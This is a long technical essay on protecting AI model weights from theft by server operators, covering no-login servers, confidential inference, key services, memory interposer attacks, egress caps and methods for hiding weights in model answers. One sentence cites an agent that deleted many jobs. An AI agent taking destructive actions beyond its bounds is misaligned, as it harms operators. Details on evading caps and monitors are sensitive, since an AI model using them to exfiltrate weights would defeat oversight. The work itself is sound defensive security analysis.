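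An agent could reduce the number of people with access if the company changed the engineers' permissions at the same time. The agent could collect evidence and propose a repair, and an engineer could approve it through a proxy without a login to the host. The agent should have to use the same proxy, with the same limits. An hourly limit on how many jobs one account can delete would have reduced the damage from the Anthropic agent that deleted a large number of them. *AOI* (2026), a research design, assigns investigation and repair to separate agents with different permissions. On an inference host, the investigating agent would need tighter restrictions on what it can read than the repair agent.

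An AI company's agent may also run on the servers it is supposed to repair. According to his biography for the talk, Palcuie has to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down. Engineers therefore need to keep their own access to the servers and the skill to repair them. Palcuie worries about the skill, because engineers who mostly approve an agent's repairs get little practice on easy incidents before they face a hard one.

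## Can a server run with no way to log in?

A proxy limits what operators can do through it, but the server behind it usually still has a shell that someone can use under an emergency rule. A company can go further and build a server with no shell, which leaves no login for an engineer to request or a tired colleague to approve.

Phones already work much like this. Apple's engineers can't log in to a customer's iPhone to see why an app froze, so they rely on the reports the phone sends and fix the fault in the next version of the software. Apple introduced AI servers built on the same principle in 2024, and Google followed in 2025.

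### Three things to remove

To build a server with no way to log in, designers have to remove the shell, the debugger and the ability to load new code. Anyone who could still load code, as an administrator normally can, could reinstall the shell or the debugger.

On an ordinary server, somebody with enough authority can change permissions. On a server without these three things, changing permissions can't give anyone a shell, because the running system doesn't contain one. An engineer who wanted a shell would have to build a new version of the operating system, get it signed and restart the server with it. The restart would clear whatever was in memory.

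Apple formally requires that its system give site-reliability staff no way around the privacy protections, even during a severe outage. The system must also prevent anyone from widening the staff's access while a server is running.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Its original servers, or *nodes*, use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. A node goes through several checks before it receives anyone's data:

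1. **Manufacture.** Apple takes high-resolution images of the node's components, seals the case and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the node again at the data center while an outside observer monitors them.
2. **Start-up.** The node runs only software that Apple has signed.
3. **The list of programs.** A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads a signed list of all the code that may run. Apple approves the list for that particular node, and nobody can add to it until the next restart.
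4. **A new disk key.** The Secure Enclave makes a random key for the node's data volume and never saves it. Anything written there before the restart becomes unreadable.
5. **The user's check.** The user's device compares the node's signed report of its software with a public log. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only approved nodes can read it.

Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and Developer Mode, a setting for testing unfinished software on Apple devices. It also stopped programs from generating new machine code as they run. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a 2024 review by a security company, notes that AI software written in Python often does this to run faster. Apple avoided the problem by writing its serving software in Swift, which is compiled before it runs. An AI company with a more conventional serving program might have to rewrite parts of it.

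The logs are just as restricted. On most servers, a program can write any text to a log, including part of a user's prompt. PCC has no general-purpose log. Only records with a fixed structure can leave a node, and Apple reviews their fields beforehand. If a record has fields only for an error code and the amount of free memory, it can't hold a sentence from a user's email.

### How engineers find a fault from outside

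If a PCC node stops answering requests, the approved measurements may show an engineer that its memory is full or that one program has stopped. The engineer can restart the node or take it out of service, and often nothing more will be needed, as with most of the failures on the NVIDIA cluster described earlier.

When a fault keeps coming back, engineers can try to reproduce it on a copy of the server that handles no real requests. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a copy like this for outside researchers. It runs almost the same software in a virtual machine on a Mac, with demonstration models, and researchers can modify and debug it freely. A similar copy would help with repairs, although a virtual machine on a Mac won't reproduce a faulty chip or the load of a busy data center.

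If the copy behaves normally, the engineers may have to add a field to the logs. They write the change, get it reviewed and signed, install it across the fleet and wait for the fault to happen again. If each round takes two days and they have five questions to answer one after another, the diagnosis takes ten days, whereas an engineer with a debugger might have needed an hour.

Apple has kept some tools for managing and debugging PCC nodes. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, has a copy of the revised contents list of Apple's PCC security guide. The list includes a chapter on "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities". Other entries cover settings that can change while a node is running. These settings need as much scrutiny as the code, since a badly designed one could change what a program reports.

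### Private Cloud Compute moves into Google's buildings

Until 2026, all PCC requests ran on Apple's chips in data centers that Apple controlled (InfoQ, 2026). In June 2026, Apple announced that some new features would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. NVIDIA says these GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

This is harder because another company's staff now look after the hardware. The usual solution is to run the sensitive program in a protected virtual machine and treat everything underneath as untrustworthy. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple uses this protection, from Intel and NVIDIA, but does not rely on it alone. The firmware and the host system beneath the virtual machine must also follow Apple's rules on published software and privileged access. Google and Apple built an open-source host system for this purpose, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in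 *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

Apple controls all the PCC software, and its devices trust only versions that Apple has approved. A Google technician can presumably still replace a broken GPU, but should not be able to run their own diagnostic program on a node that handles requests. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. For any part that could leak users' data if tampered with, security hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software.

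Some of these protections were not yet working in June. Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, but did not list the missing ones. A user who tried a new feature in July may therefore have had less protection than the finished design provides.

Apple promised more technical detail at a conference that month and an updated security guide later in the year. The contents list on ConductAtlas has chapters on newer functions such as AI agents and video analysis but none named for Google Cloud, though Apple may cover it under other headings.

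### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a similar service, which runs its Gemini models for features on users' phones and other devices. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers that have no shell access and don't let staff reach users' data, even through emergency ("break-glass") access. By default, no data leaves the protected system through monitoring, logs or crash dumps, and Google has to allow each exception. These limits are stricter than the ones Google described for emergency access to its other systems.

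Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the service. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it in 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe two sets of rules for administrators:

- **Repair rules** give staff broader powers over a server. A server can enter this state only after a fresh installation, so it has no users' data on it.
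- **Running rules** are much stricter. They override the repair rules whenever the service is loaded.

This is a sensible way to let technicians work on a machine that nobody can log in to while it is in use. They can have wide powers because the machine is empty. The server also checks its important files as it starts, to keep someone from tampering with it during a repair and then waiting for users to return. But a fresh installation erases most of the evidence of what went wrong. NCC Group found both sets of rules appropriate as written but did not test how Google's machines enforce them.

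The consultants also checked crash dumps. Google had turned dumps off in the three programs it said handle raw user data. It deliberately crashed each program while the consultants watched over a shared screen, and no dump appeared. But Google's crash-investigation tool still displayed the programs' error messages, which could contain users' data if a programmer had been careless.

Google replied that it keeps only the fixed text in these messages, which programmers wrote in advance. For example, if a program reported "Could not read message: meet me at six", staff would see only the first four words. The company acknowledged that this filter could have bugs, though Google has automated tests to catch them.

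The program that runs the model had ordinary crash dumps turned off, but two settings still allowed remote crash dumps, which matters more for weights than for conversations. Google said these dumps collected only metadata about the crash, not the contents of memory. NCC Group had to rely on Google's tools and explanations for much of this part of the review. An AI company with a similar setting should crash a test host and inspect the resulting file.

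By September 2026, Google had published an updated technical description of Private AI Compute, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Google also planned to let the service keep memories between sessions, which it had previously avoided, and to encrypt them with keys held only on users' devices.

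### Who has checked these systems?

Outsiders usually can't tell whether the software a company shows them is the software it runs. Apple's 2024 article lists a few exceptions, including the attestation in Amazon's Nitro, and PCC's public log serves the same purpose. Anyone can download and study the published software, and Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a $150,000 reward for a flaw in PCC's start-up software that undermined its privacy and security guarantees.

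Apple also pays for a regular audit. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) names Ernst & Young as the auditor for the year to April 2026. The audit covers how Apple prepares and checks nodes and protects the information inside them, but Apple explains that the auditor gives no opinion on the company's AI services.

| System | What the designers removed | Who has checked it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's chips | Remote shell, debugger, unsigned code, free-text logs | Outside researchers; Ernst & Young for the preparation of nodes | Apple's power to sign software, undiscovered flaws, sophisticated physical attacks |
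| PCC on Google Cloud | The same, once Apple has phased in all the protections | Apple has promised researchers the software and access to live nodes | The same, plus dependence on hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
| Private AI Compute | Shell access, administrators' access to users' data, ordinary crash dumps | NCC Group, partly on the basis of Google's explanations | Google's power to authorize different software |

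### Which features protect the weights?

Apple and Google built these systems to protect users' data. Apple's list of rewards for reporting security flaws, for example, has categories for attacks on users' requests but none for copying Apple's models, although Apple says it will consider any serious flaw. Some of the systems' features protect model weights just as well as user data, but others barely protect them.

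| Feature | Does it protect users' data? | Does it protect the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| No shell or debugger | Yes | Yes, on that host |
| Signed code only | Yes | Yes, unless the signed code copies them |
| Approved log fields only | Yes | Yes, but only against leaks through the logs |
| Deleting data after each request | Yes | No, because the host needs the weights for the next request |
| Integrity checks on model files | Indirectly | Against alteration, but not against copying |
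| Spreading requests over many nodes | Yes | No |
| Checks by the user's device | Yes | No |

Apple spreads requests over many nodes to make it difficult to spy on a particular person. The user's device encrypts each request so that only a few nodes can read it, and an outside company hides the user's IP address. If an attacker takes over one node in a fleet of 1,000 and traffic is spread evenly, the attacker sees about 0.1% of the requests and can't choose whose they are. But if each node holds the full model, the attacker gets all of the weights, so adding nodes to protect users also gives attackers more places to steal the weights from.

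The last row of the table is a bigger gap. A user's phone protects the user's data by sending it only to servers running approved software. That check doesn't cover the weights, which start in the company's own storage. An employee who can load them onto an ordinary server with a shell can bypass the locked-down fleet. The company needs a similar check for the weights, such as a key service that lets only approved software decrypt them.

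Removing logins from the serving fleet doesn't protect copies of the model weights kept elsewhere. Researchers may need the weights for testing or further training, and the machines they use will probably have shells, so the company has to protect those copies separately.

### The power to sign software

If a server runs only signed software, whoever can sign that software still decides what the server does. Somebody at Apple could in principle sign a version of PCC with a shell in it, or an AI company's release team could sign a serving program that sends out the weights. This could do much more damage than a stolen login, because a signed release can reach the whole fleet, while an engineer with a shell may have access to one host for an hour.

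Far fewer people should be involved, though. The 60 engineers in the earlier example would not need signing rights. A few people could hold those rights, with two required to sign each release, and a separate team could build the software from reviewed code.

A public log also makes misuse easier to discover, but it is better at deterring theft or proving what happened than at stopping a theft. Apple's devices send data only to nodes whose software appears in the log, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. However, each entry is only a fingerprint of the software, which shows that a version exists but not what it does. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software itself. A malicious version could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could examine it, and copying a terabyte can take less than half an hour.

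Most AI companies would not want to publish their serving software. They could instead have a team that can't sign releases keep a similar log internally and approve each version before the key service accepts it. An outside auditor could hold a copy of the log.

Trail of Bits objected that PCC gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys behind the attestation. NCC Group reached a similar conclusion about Google. Anderson and colleagues found strong protection against a malicious insider, but said Google itself could still expose users' data, for instance by authorizing altered software. They considered this unavoidable because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for large models.

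This objection is serious for a user who distrusts Apple or Google, but it matters much less for protecting weights, because the company that signs the software usually owns the model and has no reason to steal it. The owner needs protection from individual employees, from outsiders who take over their accounts and from other companies' staff. NCC Group's conclusion is fairly encouraging about individual employees, but it concerned users' data, and the consultants did not test whether anyone could copy the weights.

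An AI company that rents its servers would be in Apple's position at Google Cloud. It should sign the software itself, or at least its approval should be required. If the cloud provider can change the host system alone, the provider's staff keep some of the power the design was meant to remove.

### What if nobody foresaw the failure?

Trail of Bits praised most of Apple's design but thought that restricting the logs could make PCC less reliable. It also worried about *distribution drift*, in which users' requests gradually stop resembling the model's training data and the answers get worse. Measurements chosen by server engineers might not show this. Trail of Bits published its review within days of Apple's announcement, before it could inspect any of the code.

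Apple later released the source code of the program that filters PCC's logs, so researchers can see how it works. This makes the filter easier to trust but gives engineers no more information. Google's approach may help more with drift, because it lets staff see anonymous statistics combined from many users. A company can also send its models the same test questions every hour and watch for changes in the answers, though this would miss problems that appear only with real users' requests.

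It is hard to choose log fields for a failure nobody has imagined. Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 suggest what engineers would lose without logins. A log field for server type would have been enough to find the routing error. Staff who could not read any answers would have depended on users to send in examples of the stray Thai characters. The short test program for the compiler bug would work just as well for a fleet without logins.

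In these cases, losing access to conversations seems to be a bigger problem than losing the shell. A company that mainly wants to protect its weights could remove the shell and debugger but still let a few authorized staff read conversations that users have reported. However, three bugs at one company are limited evidence, and a hang that occurs only on busy hosts would be a much stronger reason to keep a debugger.

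A bad release could be worse than a puzzling fault. If a new version breaks the network connection on every node, nobody can log in to repair them. The company would have to restart the nodes with the previous signed version, so the part of the system that chooses a version must keep working when everything else is broken. The company should also install new versions on a few nodes first, though a small test did not prevent OpenAI's outage in December 2024.

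A company can remove logins from its inference hosts and still keep an emergency route into its management systems. That route must not let anyone start unsigned software on a host, or it becomes another way to get a shell.

To diagnose the remaining faults, an AI company could keep a few hosts that run a separately signed version of the software with a debugger. Apple has similarly promised to let security researchers use live PCC nodes on Google Cloud in a special research mode. The AI company's debugging hosts would normally hold dummy weights, and the company would load the real ones only as a last resort.

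Whether smaller companies can run servers this way may depend on cost. Apple and Google both design their own chips and operating systems, and Apple still needed help from Google and NVIDIA to bring PCC to rented GPUs. Neither company's technical description gives figures for outages or repair times, so another company can't easily tell how much reliability it would give up. It could find out by first converting a small part of its fleet and comparing repair times for the same kinds of faults on converted and unconverted servers.

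## Can encryption hide the weights from the people who run the machine?

An AI company can run software with no shell on the servers it rents, but the cloud provider's engineers still control the hypervisor, and technicians can open the case. Encryption can hide the weights from both groups until the weights reach the GPU's memory, where the hardware has to block access by other means.

*Confidential inference* combines encryption with that kind of hardware protection. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of the machine that administrators and programs outside it can't read. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how to build such a service. The service is designed for an attacker who may control everything outside the sealed part, including the rest of the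 host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

### From encrypted file to working model

On a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, the process has five steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the files in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a separate key service.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
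3. The processor and the GPUs each sign a report of what they are running. This is the attestation.
4. The key service compares the reports with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory, then encrypts them again for the trip to the GPUs, which decrypt them on arrival.

The report in step 3 includes a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The key service encrypts its reply with that key, so somebody who copies the reply from the network can't read it.

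The weights are no longer encrypted once they are in GPU memory, where a firewall protects them instead, as Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge*. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested part of this firewall on an H100 by trying to read the GPU's control registers from the host. Of about 4.2 million reads, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 returned some other value, and NVIDIA has not published what those registers do.

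The table shows what three people can still do at each step. The root user has an administrator's login inside the protected virtual machine and usually works for the AI company. The other two usually work for the cloud provider or its contractors.

| Step | Root user | Hypervisor engineer | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Copy encrypted files | Copy encrypted files | Take a drive of encrypted files |
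| Start-up and attestation | Change the system after the processor has taken its fingerprint | Start different software, which the report would reveal | Swap parts or attach a device to the memory |
| Key release | Request the key in the host's name | Intercept a reply that only the virtual machine can open | Forge a report, if they have stolen a signing key |
| Main memory | Read the weights and the key | See only encrypted data | Record encrypted data and sometimes work out secrets from it |
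| GPU memory | Make the serving program copy the weights | Reset or reassign the GPU, but not read its memory | Open the chip's package, and probably destroy it |

The hypervisor engineer loses the most access but can still do most of the job, including restarting virtual machines and taking faulty GPUs out of service. They can also shut the whole service down, because confidential computing is not designed to prevent that.

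Gu and colleagues found that someone in control of the host could see when certain commands went to the GPU, estimate the size of some transfers, and possibly make the GPU repeat or skip commands. None of this exposed model weights. But the researchers could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source, and they tested only one GPU at a time.

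Large models need several GPUs, and on a B300 server, software on the provider's side decides how data travels between them. Yin and Wang point out that the customer can't verify this software or its routing tables. The GPUs encrypt this traffic, so misrouted data would presumably be unreadable, but the customer still has to take more on trust than with a single GPU.

Even with encryption, the root user keeps almost all their access to the weights, because attestation shows what the machine loaded at start-up but little about what an administrator has typed since. To protect the weights from its own staff, the AI company also needs a system without logins, like Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

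### Anthropic's smaller sealed box

A company can seal only part of the serving program. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small "loader" that runs in its own virtual machine. Only the loader can decrypt the weights and pass them to the chips. The rest of the serving software runs outside that machine and sends requests to the loader. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, after several engineers have reviewed the code.

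This could make repairs much easier. Most of the software that changes often, and so most of the software that breaks, would be outside the sealed part. On-call engineers could presumably keep using shells and debuggers there without being able to read the weights. Faults inside the loader would still be hard to fix, but it should have fewer of them because it is small and rarely changes.

Anthropic chose this design partly because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing. According to the blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPUs do not yet support it, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's. The drawback is that the design depends on the hypervisor to separate the loader from everything else. Anthropic wrote that it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, so it would still have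 to trust hypervisor engineers.

Anthropic called this early research and gave no date for using it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes its own open system, criticizes the joint paper for giving only an overview and nothing others could deploy.

### Where should the key service run?

Anyone who controls the key service can bypass the rest of the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a company that stores its encrypted weights with a cloud provider and also uses the provider's key service. A hacker takes over the company's administrator account, changes the rule about who may decrypt, and decrypts the weights without accessing a GPU server.

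The company has three options:

- It can use the cloud provider's key service, which is the easiest to set up. The provider could technically use it too.
- It can run its own key service on its own machine. This keeps the provider out, but the company has to build the service securely and check the attestation reports correctly, and mistakes in either could expose the key.
- It can run the key service inside a trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is also the hardest to operate, because some of these environments have no permanent storage and would lose the key if they shut down.

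Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a host needs to decrypt the weights. This might suit a model that runs on a few machines. In a large fleet, hosts fail at unpredictable times, and each repaired host would need the key again before it could run the model again.

If the key service still accepts a software version with a known security flaw, an attacker can start that version, break into it and collect the key. The company should therefore remove flawed versions from the approved list promptly. But operators also need an earlier version to go back to when a release fails, so the company has to keep at least one approved and patch it against new flaws, even if it never expects to run it.

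### How much does it slow the model down?

Encryption hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes mainly from the encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPU, and from traffic between GPUs if the model uses several. Its size therefore depends heavily on the serving software.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that confidential computing reduced performance by under 7% for typical requests. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested H100s that repeatedly swapped one model for another. The protection reduced their throughput by about 31–41% (throughput was 45–70% higher without it). In 2026, Yin and Wang measured an 11% loss on an H200 running Qwen3.6-27B.

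Three sets of tests cover the newer Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Yin and Wang used B300s, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* did too.

| GPU | Model and set-up | Requests at once | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, adapted software | 32 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
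| B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, adapted software | 32 | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 16–64 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B on one GPU, standard settings | 128 | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | The same, with one setting changed | 128 | 9% | Yin and Wang |

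All three papers come from companies with an interest in selling this technology. NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance is close to its best result. The other two papers report large performance losses alongside their good results, which makes the good results easier to believe.

Asad and Grunseid explain one of the large losses with simple arithmetic. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with eight requests at a time. At each step, the processor sent the GPU about 185 separate commands, and the protection added about 12 microseconds to each:

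185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds

A step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so throughput fell by about a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Yin and Wang looked at a different test and blamed small copies of data between the processor and the GPU, not the commands. Under either explanation, companies can probably recover most of the speed by rewriting their serving software, although a company with its own software would have to do that work itself.

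On a protected GPU, loading the weights can slow down much more than answering requests does, and operators would notice the delay after every repair. GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gigabyte model, took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300 with vLLM's standard loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for protected GPUs. At those rates, a one-terabyte model would take about 80 minutes to load with the standard loader and just over two minutes with theirs, though a server with eight GPUs might load it faster. If a host took 80 minutes to restart, the most common repair in the fleet would become very slow.

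None of the three Blackwell tests measured a model split between two servers, as Kimi K3 would be on B200s. Asad and Grunseid expect a split model to be harder to protect efficiently. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, might avoid the problem for now. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, so a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit inside it.

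### Physical attacks on protected memory

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and data travels between them and the processor over exposed wiring. The processor encrypts this data, but researchers have shown that an *interposer*, a small device placed between the processor and a memory module, can defeat the protection.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the server starts and passes the security checks, then redirects the processor to memory that the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory.

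The TEE.fail attack affects newer servers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built equipment for under $1,000 that records the traffic to DDR5 memory, according to a second article in The Hacker News (2025). The traffic is encrypted, but the processors encrypt the same data the same way each time. The researchers used the repeated patterns to recover secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, they could also pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software without any protection.

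Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The B200 and B300 servers in the tests by Asad and Grunseid and by Yin and Wang all had Xeon 6 processors. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

Both attacks require someone to open the server, so an engineer who works remotely can't carry them out alone. A technician who replaces memory modules opens servers as part of the job. GPU memory is much harder to reach because it is built into the same package as the chip. But the technician doesn't need to reach it if the key service releases the key in response to a forged report.

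A thief may not need a technician, because they could buy a server of the same type, extract its signing key at home and use it to forge reports. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor might then send them the key to the weights, if they could also reach the service over the network. The service should therefore accept only processors on the company's list of known machines, much as Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses. It would also help to follow Apple's rule that hardware from two independent vendors must attest to sensitive parts, because one stolen key would then not be enough.

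The remaining risk is that someone could steal a key from a server on the list. The company can take a server off the list whenever somebody opens it, and put it back only after a second person has inspected the memory modules. Technicians could also swap out whole servers and repair them elsewhere, so they would have no reason to open one in the room where it runs.

### Who must the owner still trust?

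Even if every part works as designed, the owner has to trust three groups.

The chip makers design the protection, sign the firmware and certify the keys inside the chips. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values that customers use to check their GPUs. An AI company can't vet the staff of Intel or NVIDIA, and it can inspect only part of their software. However, a dishonest employee at a chip maker would need help or a separate break-in to get the encrypted weights.

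The key service's administrators are more dangerous because they decide who can decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the decryption rule can, in effect, decrypt the model.

As with servers that have no logins, the owner also has to trust the people who build and approve the software image. Someone could tamper with the program while building the image, so reviewing the source code is not enough. One remedy is a *reproducible build*, in which two teams build the image separately and check that the results are identical.

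This is still a large improvement on trusting everyone who runs the machines. Suppose that 60 on-call engineers and 200 of the cloud provider's staff could reach the weights, and that each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is 93%. If the company relies instead on three key administrators and three people who approve images, that chance falls to 6%. If any change also needs approval from two of the three people in a group, the chance that two people in the same group are willing is about 0.06%. As in the earlier example of two approvers, the 1% is invented and friends might act together. The figures also leave out the chip makers, physical attacks and stolen accounts.

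A smaller group is also easier to protect. The company can choose its own employees, vet them carefully and keep them all in one country, but it has little say over who works nights for its cloud provider. However, as with the power to sign software, each of these people can do more damage, because a bad change to the decryption rule exposes every encrypted copy. The company can delay each change to the rule by a day and alert the whole group in the meantime. This should rarely hold up a repair, because restarting a host or replacing a GPU doesn't require a new rule.

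## Would a theft by an operator be slowed or noticed?

A few people will still be able to reach readable weights, however carefully a company limits access. Anyone among them who tried to steal the weights would have to get a very large file out of the data center. The company can slow the theft by capping how much data can leave, which gives it more time to notice.

### Copying two terabytes

An *egress limit* caps the amount of data that can leave a protected environment in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt argued for using one on AI servers in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Emails and source code are small enough to leave through almost any working connection, but model weights are so large that a limit might stop even a thief who had taken over every inference host, while still letting customers get their answers. The limit applies however the thief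 got in because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, nobody can send more than 10 GB out of a data center that lets out only 10 GB.

A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy it:

| Cap | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours |
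| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |
| 1 Mbit/s on each of 1,000 hosts | 4.4 hours |

In the last row, each host sends a different thousandth of the model and stays within its own cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with 10,000 servers, in which the theft is over before anyone can intervene. The company therefore has to cap the fleet's total as well as each host's, since without a cap on each host, a thief could use the whole fleet's allowance from one machine.

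Network equipment outside the hosts should enforce both caps, because a root user could change a setting on the host itself. For the same reason, the on-call team shouldn't administer that equipment.

### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other security measures. To set them up, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected. It also saw the limits as preparation for *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the outside.

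Anthropic still listed the controls in February 2026 and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the actual limits, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to them.

In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that air-gapped networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19, it had built prototypes to measure how much such isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on matching physical security, the part that would stop a technician from carrying out a drive.

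### How low can the cap go?

The cap must be high enough to let customers' answers through. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post about the same research as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. At that rate, an average of 93 Mbit/s, a thief could send 2 TB in about two days.

One reader of the post objected that somebody would surely notice if every request failed for a whole day. A careful thief would avoid this by using only the spare capacity. If the cap were 20% above normal traffic, the thief could take 0.2 TB a day, so stealing 2 TB would take ten days.

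The company can lower the cap by compressing its answers before they leave and expanding them outside. By the blog post's estimates, this would extend the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model from one day to between five and ten days. Having the model shorten its answers first might extend the minimum to 20 days, at least for math and programming. A more extreme method uses a small model, not subject to the cap, to draft an answer and improve it by sending the large model yes-or-no questions. This could raise the minimum to 250 days, but it works on only some questions and isn't ready for use.

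### Compressing the weights

A thief can also shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reports that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief does some further training afterward to repair the damage. It estimates that this could cut the time for a theft from months to days. In the table above, a factor of 16 would reduce 185 days to about 12, and 44 hours to less than three.

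The evidence for the largest compression factors is thin. Compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model roughly 16 times lowered its score on a general-knowledge test only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost more, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% with milder compression, though the researchers gave it much less repair training. The higher estimates come partly from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but nobody fully tested how well the compressed model worked. There is also less room for further compression if a company already stores its weights in one byte or half a byte per parameter.

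Even so, a company shouldn't count on the full 185 days, because a thief who compressed the weights sixteenfold would more than cancel out the benefit of compressing the answers tenfold. Products that send images are harder still to protect. Brown and colleagues estimate that one image a day increases a typical user's traffic about fiftyfold, so the cap has to be much looser. They suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from those that send out images and sound.

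### Weights hidden in answers

Someone who controls the serving program could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and collect them through customer accounts. The traffic measured against the cap would then look normal.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking the model's answers. A separate server repeats the model's calculation with the same random numbers and flags words that the model was very unlikely to choose. Small differences in arithmetic between machines leave a little room for hidden data. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, this room was less than 0.5% of the information in the answers. They estimate that the check would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days.

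*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that the company can repeat after every answer without building up false alarms. Within the 250 answers examined, the test missed some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 TB of weights would take over 500 trillion tokens, or roughly three years of OpenAI's estimated output. The test protects a decryption key much less well, because leaking its 32 bytes would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

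By October 2026, Anthropic was running a prototype on its live service to check whether answers came from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all internal traffic between its models and the programs that use them, which had caught one rare, harmless fault.

### Routes that the cap doesn't cover

An operator may have much easier ways to get the weights out than sending them in answers to customers. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) notes that weights can leave a data center through the internet connection or through the door. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume a thief who can't plug in a USB drive, so their estimates don't apply to a dishonest technician. The company has to rely on searches at the door and the precautions for drives described earlier to guard against that person.

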